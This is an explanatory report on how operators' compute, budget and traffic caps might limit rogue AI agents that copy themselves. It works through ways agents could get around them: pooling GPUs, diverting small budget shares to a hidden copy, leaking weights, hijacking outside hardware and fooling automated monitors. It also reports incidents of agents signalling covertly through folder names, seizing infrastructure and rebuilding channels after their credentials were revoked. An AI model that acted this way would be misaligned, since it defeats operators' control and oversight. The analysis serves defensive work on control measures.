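Many agents work under limits that operators set for people. Before the Hugging Face attack, METR studied what agents could do inside four AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes how METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for ways a hostile Claude could set up a hidden operation. Agents there usually had the same tools and permissions as the employee who started them, which could give an agent enough unmonitored computing capacity to run about one copy of a frontier model.

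An employee's allowance has to cover everything they might do in a month, so it is usually far larger than one task requires. The operator could give each agent its own, smaller allowance, but employees might find this inconvenient because they would have to estimate each task's needs and request more when their estimate was too low.

### Agents that pool their allowances

A compute cap on each agent can prevent any one of them from running a copy alone, but several agents could still run one together. Suppose eight research agents have one H100 each. None of them can run the trillion-parameter model alone, but their combined 640 GB of memory would hold its 525 GB of weights at 4 bits. They would also need a connection between their machines.

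A limit on total GPUs can prevent this, but it may slow down useful work. PostTrainBench has 28 jobs of ten hours each. Running them all at once takes 28 GPUs, more than three times what the trillion-parameter copy needs. With a total cap of six GPUs, the jobs would take 50 hours, and the trillion-parameter copy would never have enough memory at 4 bits. Up to six small copies could still fit.

Even a total cap may not stop an API-dependent copy. If 50 coding agents with budgets of $5 a day each divert 5% to the same copy, it gets $12.50 a day, enough to pay for the example copy using DeepSeek V3.2. Each agent would spend only 25 cents more than normal, and the copy would account for 5% of the total, so a total cap would have to be very tight to block it.

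Traffic allowances add up in the same way. At 25 GB a day each, the model-serving company's 40 servers could send out 1,000 GB a day. About 690 GB of that would go to customers, and the remaining 310 GB a day would be enough to move 525 GB of weights in less than two days. To prevent this, the company would need a limit on the total, or a rule that servers may send data only to its customer-facing systems.

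Keeping agents apart would make pooling harder, but OpenAI's experience shows that this separation is difficult to maintain. The agents in its security test had no tool for talking to each other. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* reports that they began by creating empty folders in the shared package store and using the folder names as messages. They eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

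Agents can make plans through folder names, but folder names are a very poor way to run a model across several machines. Each token might require passing 32,768 bytes of intermediate results from one machine to the next. Folder names are commonly limited to 255 bytes, so this would take about 130 folders per token. A strict limit on traffic between agents could therefore stop them from sharing GPUs, even if they found a way to communicate. The limit would also have to cover shared storage, where agents could leave much larger files.

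### Caps that rise with use

Operators raise caps as their businesses grow, and some cloud quotas rise automatically with use. An agent that uses all the compute it can get may therefore be given a higher cap. Suppose a platform resets a team's GPU quota each month to 25% above the previous month's peak. A team that starts with eight GPUs and always uses its full quota would have 74 after ten months, enough for the assumed closed model.

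That increase might be reasonable for a team that gains customers each month. To tell the two cases apart, the operator could base the quota on useful work, such as the number of customer requests served, instead of the hardware already in use. This fails if the agent can invent requests or report the figures itself. The operator could also make each increase expire after a few weeks. A team that still needed the GPUs could ask again, but a copy that depended on them would have to get past another review.

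### Compute outside any cap

A copy on hijacked hardware uses none of the operator's GPU quota, so lowering that quota cannot stop it. The agent uses some of its own budget to break in and install the copy, but far less than most useful projects need. In the tests by Air and colleagues, making one copy took less than an hour.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in September that AI could take over the internet with a persistent botnet within a year. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as finding "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's study of television boxes. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thinks the scenario is reasonable to study but that nobody yet knows how likely it is.

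Martin has a good point about the television boxes, because no model small enough to run on them could complete the whole process. But the four servers in Palisade's replication chain show that better hardware removes that obstacle. If an operator's agents have internet access, a low GPU quota may not keep a copy from running somewhere else.

Caps can still protect the people whose hardware a copy might hijack. Someone who steals access to a cloud account gets only what its quota allows, and a new account's GPU quota is often zero. If most accounts had low limits, a copy would have to steal many of them to get the capacity of one large account. A low limit protects everyone else more than the operator who sets it, so operators may have too little reason to set one. Cloud quotas also don't help owners of physical servers and household devices.

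### Moving to outside funding

An agent could start a copy within its budget and have the copy earn money for its own server. Under the growth model's assumptions, a small copy earns $48 a day and starting another costs $144. While the operator pays for the copy's GPU, the copy can save everything it earns, so it would have the $144 after three days. If the operator's servers shut down after two days, the copy would be $48 short.

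A rogue copy may not be able to earn $48 a day. In a test that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of its four runs. This is evidence that a copy couldn't quickly support itself by honest means, but it covers only one model and a short period. A copy that stole money or computing credits might do better.

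The $5,000 itself would have been more useful to a rogue copy than anything the agent was likely to earn in four days. At $1.50 an hour, it would rent an A100 for about 139 days, even if the copy earned nothing. Operators should therefore be much more careful with cash than with the same value in API credit.

The copy would also need someone willing to rent it hardware. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes Moltbunker, a project that promises to let agents run and copy themselves on a decentralised network with no company in charge. The essay says Moltbunker is likely a cryptocurrency scam, but that a working service like it could appear within a year. Such a service might remove the identity check, though the hardware's owners would still want to be paid.

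### Environments that already have everything

A rogue agent may have its best chance of copying itself inside a company that already runs AI models. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying might be more likely in an environment built to run powerful models, according to the news site Albeu. Such a company has already paid for the servers, passed the cloud provider's identity checks and installed the software that serves the model. A rogue agent working alone would have to do all of this.

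Gray's argument also explains why experiments on isolated agents can understate the risk. An agent with a 60% chance of success at each of the four skills that Black and colleagues tested would complete the whole process only 13% of the time. If its environment supplied everything except a way to keep the copy running, the same agent would succeed 60% of the time. Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă* similarly notes that people can provide resources that remove some of the obstacles agents face in laboratory tests.

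The company's useful work needs everything that the copy needs. To serve customers, the model-serving agent must be able to add GPUs, load weights and start the software, so withholding any of these would block the service as well as the copy.

The July attack shows that agents can take control of part of such an environment. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its own computing infrastructure (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). That sounds larger than the group of servers OpenAI described, but either would be valuable to a rogue copy, although the agents used their access for other purposes. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) treats breaking into and out of computer systems as things AI has already done, and full escape and insider infiltration as hypothetical.

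A ready-made environment also has defences that a rented server would lack. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to model weights. If a copy stays inside the company, the company can also switch off the hardware it runs on once it is found. The danger would be greater if the agent used the company's resources to place copies elsewhere, because switching off the original would no longer stop them all.

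### What caps can still do

Even a cap that allows one copy can prevent a large population. If every copy made another each hour and nobody removed any, one copy would become 4,096 in twelve hours. On an account with a quota of eight GPUs, with each copy using one GPU, growth would stop at eight copies after three hours. To keep multiplying, the copies would have to obtain outside resources, which is much harder than using an account that already works.

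Time limits can also make it harder for a population of copies to replace its losses. In the growth model, the small copy must earn $44 a day to keep its population steady if the average copy survives for 18 days. If the hosting company closed every server after three days, the required income would rise to $84 a day. Honest customers would have to renew their servers just as often, so such a short limit makes more sense for test accounts than for established businesses.

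A cap also produces a useful warning when an agent reaches it. A coding agent normally has no reason to request a GPU, so a rejected request deserves attention even if it would have cost only a dollar. A spending alert would probably miss it. At the model-serving company, the same request is routine, so it is weak evidence of what the agent is doing.

Other records may reveal a copy that stays within the cap. Rein thought Anthropic's monitoring would probably miss any particular rogue action, but that an agent that kept acting would be discovered within days or, at most, weeks. To stay hidden, a copy would have to avoid leaving clues in cloud logs, billing records and network traffic, and the agents METR studied made obvious mistakes when they tried. A cap makes hiding harder because the copy must either stay small or keep requesting more compute.

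If a person has to approve each increase, a cap also forces a human decision before the copies can grow. Company safety policies may not require that decision. Air and colleagues point out that Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a reason for stricter safeguards, but dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a research category that no longer affects whether it releases a model. An operator's quota may therefore be the first thing that makes someone ask why an agent needs more hardware.

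The reviewer needs enough information to refuse a request. At the model-serving company, a person who sees only "eight more GPUs" will usually approve, because customers may suffer if the servers arrive late. A request is much easier to judge if it includes the customer traffic and the program that will run on the new server. Tight limits can backfire by giving an agent a reason to seek computing capacity elsewhere.

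### Restricting what the resources are for

A cap limits how much of a resource an agent can use, while a purpose restriction limits what the agent can use it for. For example, an operator might let an agent start 20 servers but require each one to run the company's approved program. A separate rogue copy needs at least one unapproved program and the useful service needs none, so this restriction can block the copy without blocking the service, even though both need the same GPUs.

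Purpose restrictions suit the model-serving agent best, because it can change the number of servers without needing permission to change the software they run. The company would also need to check who sends requests to the model, because an API-dependent copy could use the approved service like an ordinary customer.

A list of approved programs would be too restrictive for a coding agent, because its job is to write and run new ones. It is much easier to give the agent no GPUs, restrict its API key to one machine and limit its outgoing traffic. These limits don't require anyone to understand every program the agent writes.

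The research agent is harder to restrict because it needs a GPU and the freedom to run new code. In Anthropic's August study, a monitor had to approve each training program before it ran. Five agents working for 48 hours could complete up to 480 half-hour runs on each flaw. A person spending five minutes on each check would need 40 hours, so an automated monitor is the only practical choice for most projects.

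Automated monitors can make mistakes, and an agent may be able to manipulate them. Rein found that simple tricks worked reliably against one of Anthropic's monitors, although the models were very bad at using them. A fixed GPU quota doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't depend on the agent's explanation of its code. It can serve as a backup when a monitor wrongly approves something.

*AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes permissions that can change during a task, so that operators can revoke an agent's authority in response to its behaviour, its surroundings and other signs of risk. For example, an agent that began scanning unfamiliar networks could lose its right to start servers even if it had plenty of money left. The temporary credentials that Amazon introduced for its infrastructure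 agent in August 2026 are a narrower version, since they cover only one approved operation.

Tang and Saadé also want records of what each agent is authorized to do and how that authority passes between agents. These records could make total caps much more effective. If an agent starts ten subagents, the platform could count their GPU time against the first agent's allowance instead of giving each a new one. The records would help less against the July agents, which recruited others that already had their own budgets.

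Revoking permission also doesn't remove what an agent has already built. After OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials in early July, the agents soon had a new message board. If an agent has started a server, the operator also has to find it and shut it down. An automatic time limit on every server would eventually shut it down even if nobody knew the copy was there.
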